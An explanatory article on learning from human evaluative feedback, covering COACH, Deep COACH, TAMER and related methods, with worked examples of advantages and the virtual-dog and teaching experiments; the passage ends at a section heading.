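# Interactive reinforcement learning from human reward signals: COACH and Deep COACH

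## The setting: a person rewards an agent while it learns

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, using a person's feedback on what it does. The person watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad", and each signal changes the agent's behaviour slightly. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error using a numerical signal. A programmer usually supplies that signal by writing a reward function in advance, a formula that scores what the agent does, but COACH uses the person's feedback instead. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended it to agents that receive raw pixels in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent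 Human Feedback*, and called the extended version Deep COACH.

In the 2017 experiments, the learner was a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with a camera, placed near a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Every 33 milliseconds it selected one of five actions: forward, backward, rotate clockwise, rotate counterclockwise, or nothing. The trainer (the person who watches the agent and gives feedback while it learns) held a Nintendo Wii controller whose buttons sent +1, +4 or −1. To teach the robot to go to the ball, a trainer would press +1 when it turned towards the ball or rolled closer, and −1 when it wandered off. Moves followed by +1 would become more frequent. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking that the behaviour worked.

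That is fast. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, or about 3,600 times in two minutes, which is far more often than a person can press a button, so the great majority of its choices must have received no individual feedback. The trainer was also one of the paper's authors, so the two-minute result shows what someone who knows the algorithm well can do with it. A newcomer might need longer or might fail.

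The method is nevertheless meant for newcomers. MacGlashan and colleagues observe that programming a robot is hard and that people often struggle to specify what they expect of one. They point to animal training as proof that people can teach a great deal with simple positive and negative signals. Trainers have taught animals to guide blind people, find mines in the ocean and detect cancer. An algorithm may not learn as much from the same signals. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classes COACH under evaluative advice, meaning information that critiques an agent's current or past behaviour, and notes that a person can give it without knowing the solution to the task. They only need to judge the result of an action. For example, many people who could not steer a robot to a ball or program one to go there can see whether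 it is getting closer.

### The formal problem

Both papers describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decision making. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s′|s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that move;
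- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward now counts for compared with the same reward later.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

Arumugam and colleagues state that the agent has no access to the reward function R, even if one exists and somebody could write it down. Instead, a trainer has a target policy, which is the behaviour they want the agent to learn. At each step the agent observes the state and acts, the environment moves to its next state, and the trainer gives a number f as feedback. In Deep COACH f is −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means the trainer gave no feedback. The agent has to learn the target policy from these numbers, most of which are zero.

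The standard measures of how good an action is all depend on R, which the agent never receives and the trainer may never have formulated. MacGlashan and colleagues use π* both for the policy that maximises reward and for the trainer's target policy, in effect assuming that what the trainer wants would be optimal under some reward function. This assumption is harmless for a robot that should go to a ball, but harder to justify for one of the Deep COACH tasks, walking laps around a room, which Arumugam and colleagues describe as non-Markovian.

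### Policies, values and advantages

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability π(s, a) to each action a in each state s, and the probabilities in each state sum to 1.

As a toy example for what follows, suppose a robot stands far from a ball and has three actions. *Forward* brings it near the ball. *Detour* takes it behind a chair, and from there it always moves to the same spot near the ball on the next step. *Leave* sends it out of the door, which ends the run. Once near the ball, the robot always rolls up to it and collects a reward of 10, which also ends the run. No other move earns a reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

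The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. Each defines the other:

V(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state, V, is the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Near the ball, V is 10, so going forward from the far state has Q = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The place behind the chair has a value of 9 by the same calculation, so the detour has Q = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving has Q = 0.

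The value of the far state depends on how often the robot takes each action. Suppose that early in training it leaves 80% of the time and tries each of the other two actions 10% of the time. Then V = 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.71. If it later goes forward 90% of the time, takes the detour 10% of the time and never leaves, V rises to 8.91.

The advantage of an action is the difference between the two quantities:

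A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

| Action in the far state | Q | Advantage early in training | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 9 | +7.29 | +0.09 |
| Detour | 8.1 | +6.39 | −0.81 |
| Leave | 0 | −1.71 | −8.91 |

The detour has the same consequences in both columns, but its advantage falls from strongly positive to negative because the robot's usual behaviour now does better than the detour. The advantage of going forward shrinks almost to zero, although forward is still the robot's best action. MacGlashan and colleagues make the same argument in symbols, also with three actions. COACH relies on their claim that human praise and blame behave much more like the advantage columns than like the Q column.

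### How an actor-critic learns

"Actor-critic" in the algorithm's name refers to an older family of learning methods with two components. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic is a running estimate of V, which the algorithm uses to evaluate each action. With an ordinary reward function, one round of learning goes as follows.

1. The actor draws an action according to its probabilities in the current state.
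2. The environment returns a reward r and a new state.
3. The critic computes the temporal-difference error: δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state).
4. If δ is positive, the actor makes the action it just took more probable in that state; if δ is negative, less probable. The critic also corrects its own estimate of V(state), moving it part of the way towards r + γV(next state).

The temporal-difference error is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. Suppose the robot is early in training and its critic's values are correct. When it goes forward from the far state, it gets no reward and lands near the ball, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 1.71 = 7.29. This equals the advantage of going forward, because each action in the toy example has only one possible outcome. If outcomes were random, individual errors would vary, but with correct values their average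 would still equal the advantage. This is what MacGlashan and colleagues mean when they call the temporal-difference error an unbiased estimate of the advantage. On the next step the robot reaches the ball and δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The policy doesn't change, despite the large reward, because the value of the near state already included that reward.

A real critic does not begin with correct values. If all its values start at zero, the move forward from the far state produces δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 on the first successful run, so the actor learns nothing from that move. Only contact with the ball gives an error, of 10. If the critic corrects its estimate by half the error, the value of being near the ball becomes 5, and on the second run the same move forward earns δ = 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Credit spreads backwards from the reward over successive runs, and in a long task it takes many runs to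 reach the early decisions. A person who can see the ball knows on the first run that going forward was right. COACH is meant to avoid this delay by replacing δ in step 4 with the trainer's f, so it has no critic of its own.

*Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes actor-critic methods as online approximations to policy iteration, a procedure that alternates between computing the value of a policy and using those values to improve it. After each move, an actor-critic method makes a small update to its value estimates, using temporal differences, and to its policy, using a gradient step.

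Except in very small problems, a policy has parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and changing them changes the probabilities of the actions. The policy's performance, for instance the average discounted reward it collects from the start of a run, depends on all these parameters together. The policy gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which performance would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A policy-gradient method takes a gradient step by moving every parameter a small distance in proportion to its entry, then estimates the gradient again from new experience and repeats. It stops at a local optimum, where no small adjustment improves performance, although a quite different policy may still be better. The word "convergent" in COACH refers to reaching such a local optimum, provided the feedback has the right form.

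Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) explain the benefit of small steps in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The dominant approach at the time was to estimate the value of each action and always take the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates for forward and detour are 9.01 and 8.99, a tiny correction can reverse their order, and the robot switches from always going forward to always taking the detour. Such jumps were a key obstacle to proving that value-based methods converge. In a policy-gradient method, a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the action probabilities.

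Sutton and colleagues also show that the gradient depends only on the relative values of the actions within each state. Adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the gradient unchanged, so the advantage can replace Q. This makes the human trainer's job easier, because the trainer only has to judge how the last action compared with the alternatives, not how valuable it is to be near a ball.

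### What the two methods set out to do

James MacGlashan, of the company Cogitai, and seven co-authors at Brown University, North Carolina State University and Washington State University presented COACH at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. Their quarrel was with an assumption in earlier algorithms for learning from people, namely that a trainer's response to an action depends on the behaviour the trainer is teaching and is independent of what the agent currently tends to do. They tested this on human participants and concluded that it is false. They then built an algorithm for feedback that does shift with the agent's behaviour, and tried it on the TurtleBot to find out whether it could cope with a fast, noisy physical machine. (An unrelated method, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, shares the acronym; in it, as *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective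 Human Feedback* (2019) describes, the trainer suggests increasing or decreasing an action.)

The robot's simple policy scored each action with a weighted sum of image features. MacGlashan and colleagues had built these features by hand around the colours of the ball and the cylinder, so a task with different objects would have needed new ones. Dilip Arumugam of Stanford University and three colleagues at Brown, including Michael Littman, who had also worked on the original COACH, wanted a policy that starts from the raw image, so they used a deep neural network. Deep networks normally need a lot of data, but a person will press a button only so many times before giving up. Much of Deep COACH's design is meant to help the network learn from this limited feedback.

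Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in the video game Minecraft, where their agent learned two tasks from pixels in 10 to 15 minutes each, with fewer than one hundred feedback signals. The paper's authors again did the training, two of them this time. They say they aimed to show the possible benefits of this kind of training, and they do not argue that most users would succeed.

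## Earlier ways to read the person's signal

Before COACH, researchers had built systems that interpreted a trainer's signal, such as a +1, in one of three ways. Some systems used it in place of the missing reward R, which the agent tries to maximize. Others treated it as a score for the last action, which the agent learns to predict. A third group treated it as a judgment of whether that action was right.

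### A reward to maximise

Treating feedback as reward is the easiest option to program because existing reinforcement learning algorithms work almost unchanged. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, did this with Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chatted in the rooms of an imaginary mansion. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions: stay silent, raise sports or politics in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users announce that they share some complaint), comment on the state of the room, or introduce two users to each other.

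Users trained Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". Cobot also treated gestures they already made to one another, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker feedback. It attributed each signal to its most recent action and learned with a variant of the policy-gradient method of Sutton and colleagues. It kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present.

Between May and October 2000, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. 218 of them gave 20 or fewer, and for most people the learned policy stayed close to random choice. But Cobot learned from the few who had firm tastes and kept giving feedback. One user who liked roll calls gave 594 signals, and the policy for that user chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Another who preferred social commentary gave 69 signals, and the policy for that user chose it with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under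 random choice.

Cobot learned what these two users wanted, but its average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. According to Isbell and colleagues, this happened because users' tastes changed as the novelty wore off and because satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues applied the same reading to an artificial arm in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011). A myoelectric prosthesis turns electrical signals from the wearer's muscles into movement. The researchers recorded these signals from one able-bodied volunteer, who repeatedly reached, relaxed and pulled back an arm. A controller used the recordings to set the speeds of a simulated arm's elbow and wrist. The trainer saw the arm's current position with the target position drawn over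 it, and pressed a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The reward was 0 when the trainer pressed nothing.

Unlike COACH, this controller used a critic. It computed the temporal-difference error δ, with the trainer's number as the reward r, and used δ to update both the critic and the actor. The actor drew each joint speed from a bell curve, and learning adjusted the curve's centre and width. The trainer taught each joint separately, then both together. After less than ten minutes of human interaction, the arm followed the target angles for most of a test on muscle signals from a different day. This was a success for treating feedback as reward, although the study used only one volunteer's recordings and a simulated arm.

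The critic causes trouble when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback, as Cobot's users did. Suppose the critic has learned to predict +0.5 for a good movement. If the trainer then stops pressing the key, r drops to 0 and δ becomes −0.5, so the update makes that movement less likely. Pilarski and colleagues explain that such a change in feedback widens the bell curve and makes the arm experiment again. This helps if the trainer wants something new, but the researchers warn that prolonged inconsistent feedback may degrade a good policy.

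Praise can also do damage. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for every move towards a goal and 0 for every other move, and the robot is standing next to the goal. Stepping onto the goal earns 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Stepping away earns 0 and stepping back earns 1, and the robot can then do the same again. Let L be the value of repeating this loop forever. One round pays 0 now and 1 a step later, and after two steps the robot is back where it started:

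L = 0 + γ × 1 + γ²L, so L = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, looping is worth L = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 49.7, while finishing the task is worth 1. An agent that maximises reward will therefore avoid the goal, even though the trainer praised it only for approaching. A loop like this, in which the agent repeatedly collects praise and never finishes, is called a positive reward cycle.

MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulated grid. A program acted as the trainer, giving +1 for each action that matched an optimal policy and +5 for reaching the goal. The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q and takes the action with the highest estimate. It performed badly because it tried to avoid ending the episode. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bonus of 5 was far too small, since it would have to exceed 49.7 to outweigh a loop like the one above.

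A trainer could remove the loop by giving −1 for each step away, since a round would then be worth −1 + 0.99 = −0.01. But they would have to do this wherever a loop was possible, and a little leniency would make looping worthwhile again. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed that people lean towards positive reward, and attributed what they call "positive circuits" to this bias. They concluded that agents learning from human reward must discount the future heavily in tasks that end at a goal. In the example, finishing is worth more than looping once γ falls below about 0.62. At γ = 0.6, however, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its full value, so the agent barely takes distant consequences into account.

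Another remedy is to turn episodic tasks into continuing ones, which have no end. Knox and Stone found in a 2015 article that this reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes solved it, according to the abstract quoted in the blog post *Reinforcement learning when a human is the one providing the rewards*. But in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they had found that mostly positive feedback caused trouble in continuing tasks too when the agent's updates were biased towards nearby states.

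Many people watching live would probably soon stop praising a robot that shuttles back and forth. Their feedback for stepping back would then change while the state and action stayed the same, which a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) cannot represent.

### A score to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided the loop by dropping the sum over future rewards. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), relies on the trainer to think ahead. A person who praises a robot for turning towards a ball has already considered where the turn leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up later praise. It only has to learn which action the trainer would score highest in each state. When the agent is next to the goal, finishing scores 1 and stepping away scores 0, so it finishes.

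TAMER assumes that the trainer's feedback follows some function H(s, a), which gives a score for each action in each state. The agent estimates this function by regression, meaning that it fits a formula to the feedback it has received. In the version that Knox and Stone tested, the program describes a state and action with a list of numerical features, x, and multiplies each feature by a weight from a list w. The sum of the products is the predicted score, Ĥ(s, a) = w · x. When the trainer gives feedback f, the agent makes two calculations:

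1. error = f − Ĥ(s, a)
2. new w = w + α × error × x

Here α is the step size. Suppose α is 0.2 and going forward has a single feature, equal to 1, with a weight of 0. The trainer's first +1 raises the predicted score to 0.2, and the second raises it to 0.36. With more +1s, it approaches 1. Praise can also lower a score. If the prediction is 0.8 and the trainer gives only +0.5, the error is −0.3 and the prediction falls to 0.74.

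TAMER makes no update when f = 0, because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent is already good enough. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. Most reinforcement learning agents also need to try actions at random, but here repeated criticism lowers a bad action's score until another action scores higher. Knox and Stone note that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action or cannot judge its value.

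Matching a signal to an action is easy in Tetris, where the agent makes less than one decision per second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build momentum to climb out. There the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a person presses a key. TAMER assumes that the trainer was responding to one action. It uses a probability distribution over human reaction times to estimate how likely each recent action is to be that one, and divides the credit among them accordingly.

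For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose a signal arrives just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, so 0.10 seconds of it fall inside the 0.40-second window, and it gets 0.25 of the credit. The two actions before that get 0.375 each. The agent multiplies each action's features by its credit, adds up the results, and makes a single regression update on the total.

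The trainers in these experiments were not the researchers, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The fastest comparable learning algorithm that Knox and Stone found in earlier work cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other algorithms eventually cleared far more, including one that reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents that at first did better than a carefully tuned reinforcement learning algorithm, which caught up after about five episodes.

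A weighted sum of features is too simple for raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The input was the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Before training began, the researchers fitted an encoder, a network that compresses each input to 100 numbers from which a second network can approximately rebuild the screens. This step used screens from random play and needed no human feedback. They then froze the encoder, so the trainer's signals had to teach only a small network that uses the 100 numbers to predict a score for each of the four actions.

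Deep TAMER also uses a different error. For each recent action it computes

weight × (Ĥ(s, a) − f)²

where the weight is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. The original TAMER compares f with the credit-weighted sum of the predictions. If two actions share the credit for a +1 equally and have predicted scores of 2 and 0, that sum is already 1, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this closer to what trainers mean, since a person usually judges particular actions.

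The other addition is a feedback replay buffer, which stores every signal together with the actions it might refer to. The network learns from each new signal immediately and also trains on stored signals every ten time steps. Trainers gave feedback only about once every 25 steps, so the buffer lets the network learn from each signal many times.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up bowling better than their trainers. The original TAMER failed on the same images, as did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms given the same 15 minutes. Bowling suits this kind of training because a throw involves few decisions and the falling pins show whether it was good. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving feedback, 2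 to 4 seconds after the decisive actions, so the researchers got better results from a window of up to 4 seconds than from a distribution concentrated on short delays. They tested only bowling. Arumugam and colleagues later compared Deep TAMER with Deep COACH in Minecraft.

### A label of right or wrong

TAMER fits its regression to the numerical value of the feedback, so a trainer who gives +4 produces a different model from one who gives +1 for the same behaviour. Griffith and colleagues' Policy Shaping (2013) and Loftin and colleagues' SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, 2015) ignore the size of the feedback. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe them, both treat feedback as discrete evidence about the target policy. "Good" suggests that the action belongs to that policy, and "bad" suggests that it does not. A single signal is not conclusive, because trainers make mistakes.

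Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns these signals into a probability that the action is right. Suppose that each label is correct with probability C, that mistakes are independent, and that before any feedback the action is as likely to be right as wrong. If the action has received Δ more "good" labels than "bad" ones, then

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

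For a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, one "good" gives a probability of 0.8. Two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One "good" and one "bad" cancel out and return the probability to 0.5. Policy Shaping favours actions in line with these probabilities. (MacGlashan and colleagues also use the phrase "policy shaping" for a way of giving feedback, which has nothing to do with this algorithm.)

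SABL's model also includes how often the trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, which makes silence informative. A trainer who rarely praises but criticises most mistakes might stay silent after 90% of right actions and 30% of wrong ones. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, this trainer's silence raises the probability that it is right to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Another trainer might praise most right actions and ignore most mistakes, staying silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, in which case silence lowers the probability to 0.2.

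SABL can learn these rates, so the agent does not need to know in advance which kind of trainer it has. If a trainer mostly stays silent after actions that other feedback suggests are right, SABL starts to treat silence as evidence that an action is right. TAMER discards this information, and Pilarski's controller treats silence as a reward of zero from every trainer.

### The assumption they share

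TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL all assume that the feedback for an action does not depend on the agent's current policy, an assumption that MacGlashan and colleagues tested and rejected. TAMER assumes it depends on the state and the action. Policy Shaping and SABL assume it depends on whether the action fits the target policy, allowing for the trainer's mistakes and silences.

Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make H a "moving target". They had not tested the idea, but they recommended regression methods that can adapt as new feedback arrives. TAMER can therefore follow a rising standard, but only by overwriting its old scores.

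In the earlier example, the robot usually leaves through the door early in training, and the trainer praises it three times for taking the detour behind the chair. Later it usually goes straight to the ball, and the trainer criticises the same detour three times. The detour's advantage was +6.39 early in training and −0.81 later, so by that measure all six signals were correct. But both algorithms treat the praise and the criticism as contradictory. In Policy Shaping, the six labels cancel out, and the probability that the detour is right returns to 0.5, as if the trainer had given no feedback. With a step size of 0.2, TAMER's score for the detour rises to 0.49 and then falls to −0.24.

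## How people's feedback depends on the agent's behaviour

The trainer in the detour example praises an action early in training and criticises it later. MacGlashan and colleagues ran an online experiment to test whether real people do this.

### The virtual-dog experiment

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Wang (2020), one of the paper's co-authors, describes the layout in a doctoral thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*. The grid had two rows of five squares. The dog started in the bottom row, one square from the left, and the goal was in the bottom right corner, with two green squares in between. There were three possible routes:

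- A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares and reached the goal in three steps.
- A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down to the goal, in five steps.
- An "alright" dog stepped left first, then went up and round by the top row, in seven steps.

The researchers told participants that earlier training had made their dog bad, alright or good, and showed them examples of each. Participants then watched three episodes and set a slider between −50 and 50 after every step. Zero meant "do nothing". Labels marked praise and treats on the positive side, and scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side. The slider returned to zero before each response.

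The feedback had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had fixed its route in advance. The first two episodes differed between three groups of participants, but in the last episode every dog took the "alright" route. Everyone therefore saw the dog take the same first step left from the same square. If feedback depended only on the state and the action, the three groups would have given similar feedback on average.

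| Group | Episodes 1 and 2 | Episode 3 | Mean feedback for the first step of episode 3 | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

MacGlashan and colleagues found that responses differed across the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple comparisons), while the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly. They also tested each group's responses against zero. Responses leaned towards praise in the improving group (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05) and towards criticism in the steady group (Z = −3.15, p < 0.01) and the degrading group (Z = −2.33, p < 0.05).

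People gave the same step from the same square different feedback depending on what the dog had done before, contrary to the assumption behind TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL. The evidence that people in the improving group praised the step is weaker. A Z of 1.71 passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which tests only for a deviation in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p of about 0.09. The group was also divided, with at least half of its members giving the step 24 or more and others criticising it strongly enough to pull the mean down to 9.8.

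Neither the paper's description of the experiment nor the one in Wang's thesis gives the number of participants. The means, standard deviations and Z values are consistent with roughly 15 to 20 people per group, but this is only a rough estimate. Wang's thesis describes the same experiment and adds no new participants, so this one study still seems to be the only evidence for the result.

### Comparing the responses with the advantage

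MacGlashan and colleagues go further and call the advantage (how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state) a good model of human feedback. A rough calculation shows what it predicts here. Suppose each step costs 1, each green square costs another 5, and there is no discounting. The bad route is then worth −13, the alright route −7 and the good route −5. Suppose also that a dog that has stepped left always goes round by the top row, so that stepping left is worth −7 whatever the dog did before. Its advantage is −7 minus the value of the dog's usual route:

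- improving group: −7 − (−13) = +6
- steady group: −7 − (−7) = 0
- degrading group: −7 − (−5) = −2

Different penalties would change the sizes but not the signs, as long as crossing the grass is bad enough to make the long way round worthwhile. The researchers' choice of statistical tests fits the same pattern, with one-sided tests for the improving and degrading groups and a two-sided test for the steady group.

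The advantage correctly predicts the sign of the feedback from the improving and degrading groups, but not from the steady group. It predicts feedback of about zero for that group, whose mean was −18.3, the most negative of the three. A simple explanation is that stepping left is a mistake under the target policy, and people criticise mistakes. A fixed right-or-wrong label would therefore account for the steady and degrading groups, but not for the improving group, where people tended to praise a wrong step because the dog had done worse before.

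A defender of the advantage model could reply that the steady group expected the dog to learn. These participants had watched it set off to the left twice and had a chance to criticise it each time. Wang suggests that trainers may become disappointed when an agent stays at the same level for a long time, and may then give zero or even negative feedback for behaviour they once praised. If the participants thought their criticism had worked, they might have expected the dog to take the good route half the time. Its expected value would then be −6, and the advantage of stepping left would be −1.

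That gives the correct sign, but it can't explain why the steady group's mean was more negative than the degrading group's. Even if participants were certain that the dog had learned the good route, the advantage would only fall to −2, the same as in the degrading group. But with groups of 15 to 20, the 7.5-point gap between the means is about as large as its standard error, so the order could easily be chance.

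The bigger problem with the reply is that the researchers did not report asking participants what they expected the dog to do. Without this, almost any negative number can be explained by assuming a suitable expectation. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a trainer would need to see the agent's policy directly to give feedback exactly equal to the advantage. Trainers instead have to estimate the policy from the agent's actions, and two people watching the same dog may estimate it differently. The experiment therefore shows that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but not that it equals the advantage.

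### Three strategies from animal training

The other argument for the advantage comes from behaviour analysis, the study of how rewards and punishments change behaviour. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people who train in this field learn three strategies, all of which depend on the learner's current behaviour.

**Diminishing returns** means giving less and less praise for a good action as the agent adopts it. In Wang's example, a puppy gets a large treat for learning to sit, while a well-trained adult dog may get nothing for sitting. MacGlashan and colleagues value this strategy because it saves the trainer effort and removes the need for separate training and working phases.

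The advantage shrinks in the same way. In the earlier example of the robot and the ball, going forward was worth 9 and leaving was worth 0. Suppose the robot goes forward with probability p and otherwise leaves. The value of the state is then V = 9p, and the advantage of going forward is

A = 9 − 9p = 9(1 − p)

The advantage of going forward is 8.1 when the robot goes forward 10% of the time, 4.5 at 50%, 0.9 at 90% and zero when it always goes forward. In any task, no action has a positive advantage once the policy is optimal, so a trainer whose feedback followed the advantage exactly would never praise an optimal agent.

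**Differential feedback** means matching the size of the feedback to the size of the improvement or deterioration. This follows from the definition of the advantage. Suppose a virtual dog normally takes the good route, but this time it steps right and must then cross both green squares. The advantage of that step is −13 − (−5) = −8, compared with −2 for stepping left, so the trainer should criticise the step right four times as strongly as the step left. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such differences can highlight the most important behaviours and convey some urgency about learning them.

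**Rewarding improvement**, which MacGlashan and colleagues call "policy shaping", means praising a mediocre action while it is a step up and criticising it once the agent can do better. The robot's detour fits this pattern. If the robot rarely takes the detour, the detour's advantage is about 8.1 − 9p, which turns negative once p, the probability of going forward, exceeds about 0.9. Rewarding improvement gives the trainer something to praise even when the agent is far from the target behaviour and unlikely to hit on it by chance. Trainers in the improving group of the dog experiment praised the mediocre action, but they had no chance to criticise it later because the experiment ended before the dog could get any better.

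These derivations show that feedback that follows the advantage function would resemble expert animal training, which is a good reason to build an agent that can learn from it. But they provide little evidence about how untrained people use a feedback button. If trainers have to be taught these strategies, some people probably don't use them by default.

### Reward and punishment as communication

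Mark Ho and Michael Littman, two of the COACH paper's co-authors, had already studied untrained teachers in more detail. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported them again with five more.

Ho and colleagues asked what people expect a learner to do with praise. A teacher might offer praise as a reward for the learner to collect, which they call reinforcement, or as a sign that the action was right, which they call communication. Positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that give the learner a net gain in reward, can distinguish the two. A teacher who thinks of praise as a reward should avoid creating these loops, while a teacher who only wants to mark actions as right or wrong has no reason to avoid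 them.

The task took place on a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right corner by following a path up the left side and along the top. The other four squares were garden, where the dog was not supposed to go.

In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback on 24 single moves by 24 different dogs. They used a slider that ran from −1 (a shock) through −0.5 (scolding), 0 (nothing) and 0.5 (praise) to 1 (treats). Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one positive reward cycle. For instance, a dog could follow the path for three steps, turn off through the garden and return to the start, earning an average of +1.20 per lap.

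A belief that scolding outweighs praise does not explain these loops, since 35 of the 39 participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. The wording of the scale also made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half used only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

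People meant different things by their praise. About 15 of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this "state training" and suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. Neither a right-or-wrong label nor the advantage for the full task explains such praise well, because turning back along the path is neither correct nor an improvement when the dog is supposed to reach the house.

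The last three experiments replaced the pre-programmed dog with agents that learned from the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms treated feedback as reward to maximise. The other two treated it as evidence of which policy the teacher had in mind, and inferred that policy using Bayes' rule. In one experiment the dogs took a random action 20% of the time, and in another they never did. In the third, the agent was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

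In all three, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they had far more success teaching the complete route to learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising learners often walked back and forth collecting praise and never entered the house. These algorithms could learn the task, at least in the version with random actions, where a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished wandering could teach all six. But the human teachers did not cut back their praise to stop the loops. Learners that were better at maximising reward tended to be harder for people to train.

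These results are strong evidence against treating feedback as reward, and so support one of the reasons for developing COACH. They give less support to the advantage model. In the communication model that Ho and colleagues favour, feedback labels each action by whether it fits the target policy. That label does not change as the agent improves, so the model makes the same assumption that MacGlashan and colleagues rejected in SABL and Policy Shaping.

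### Why praise fades

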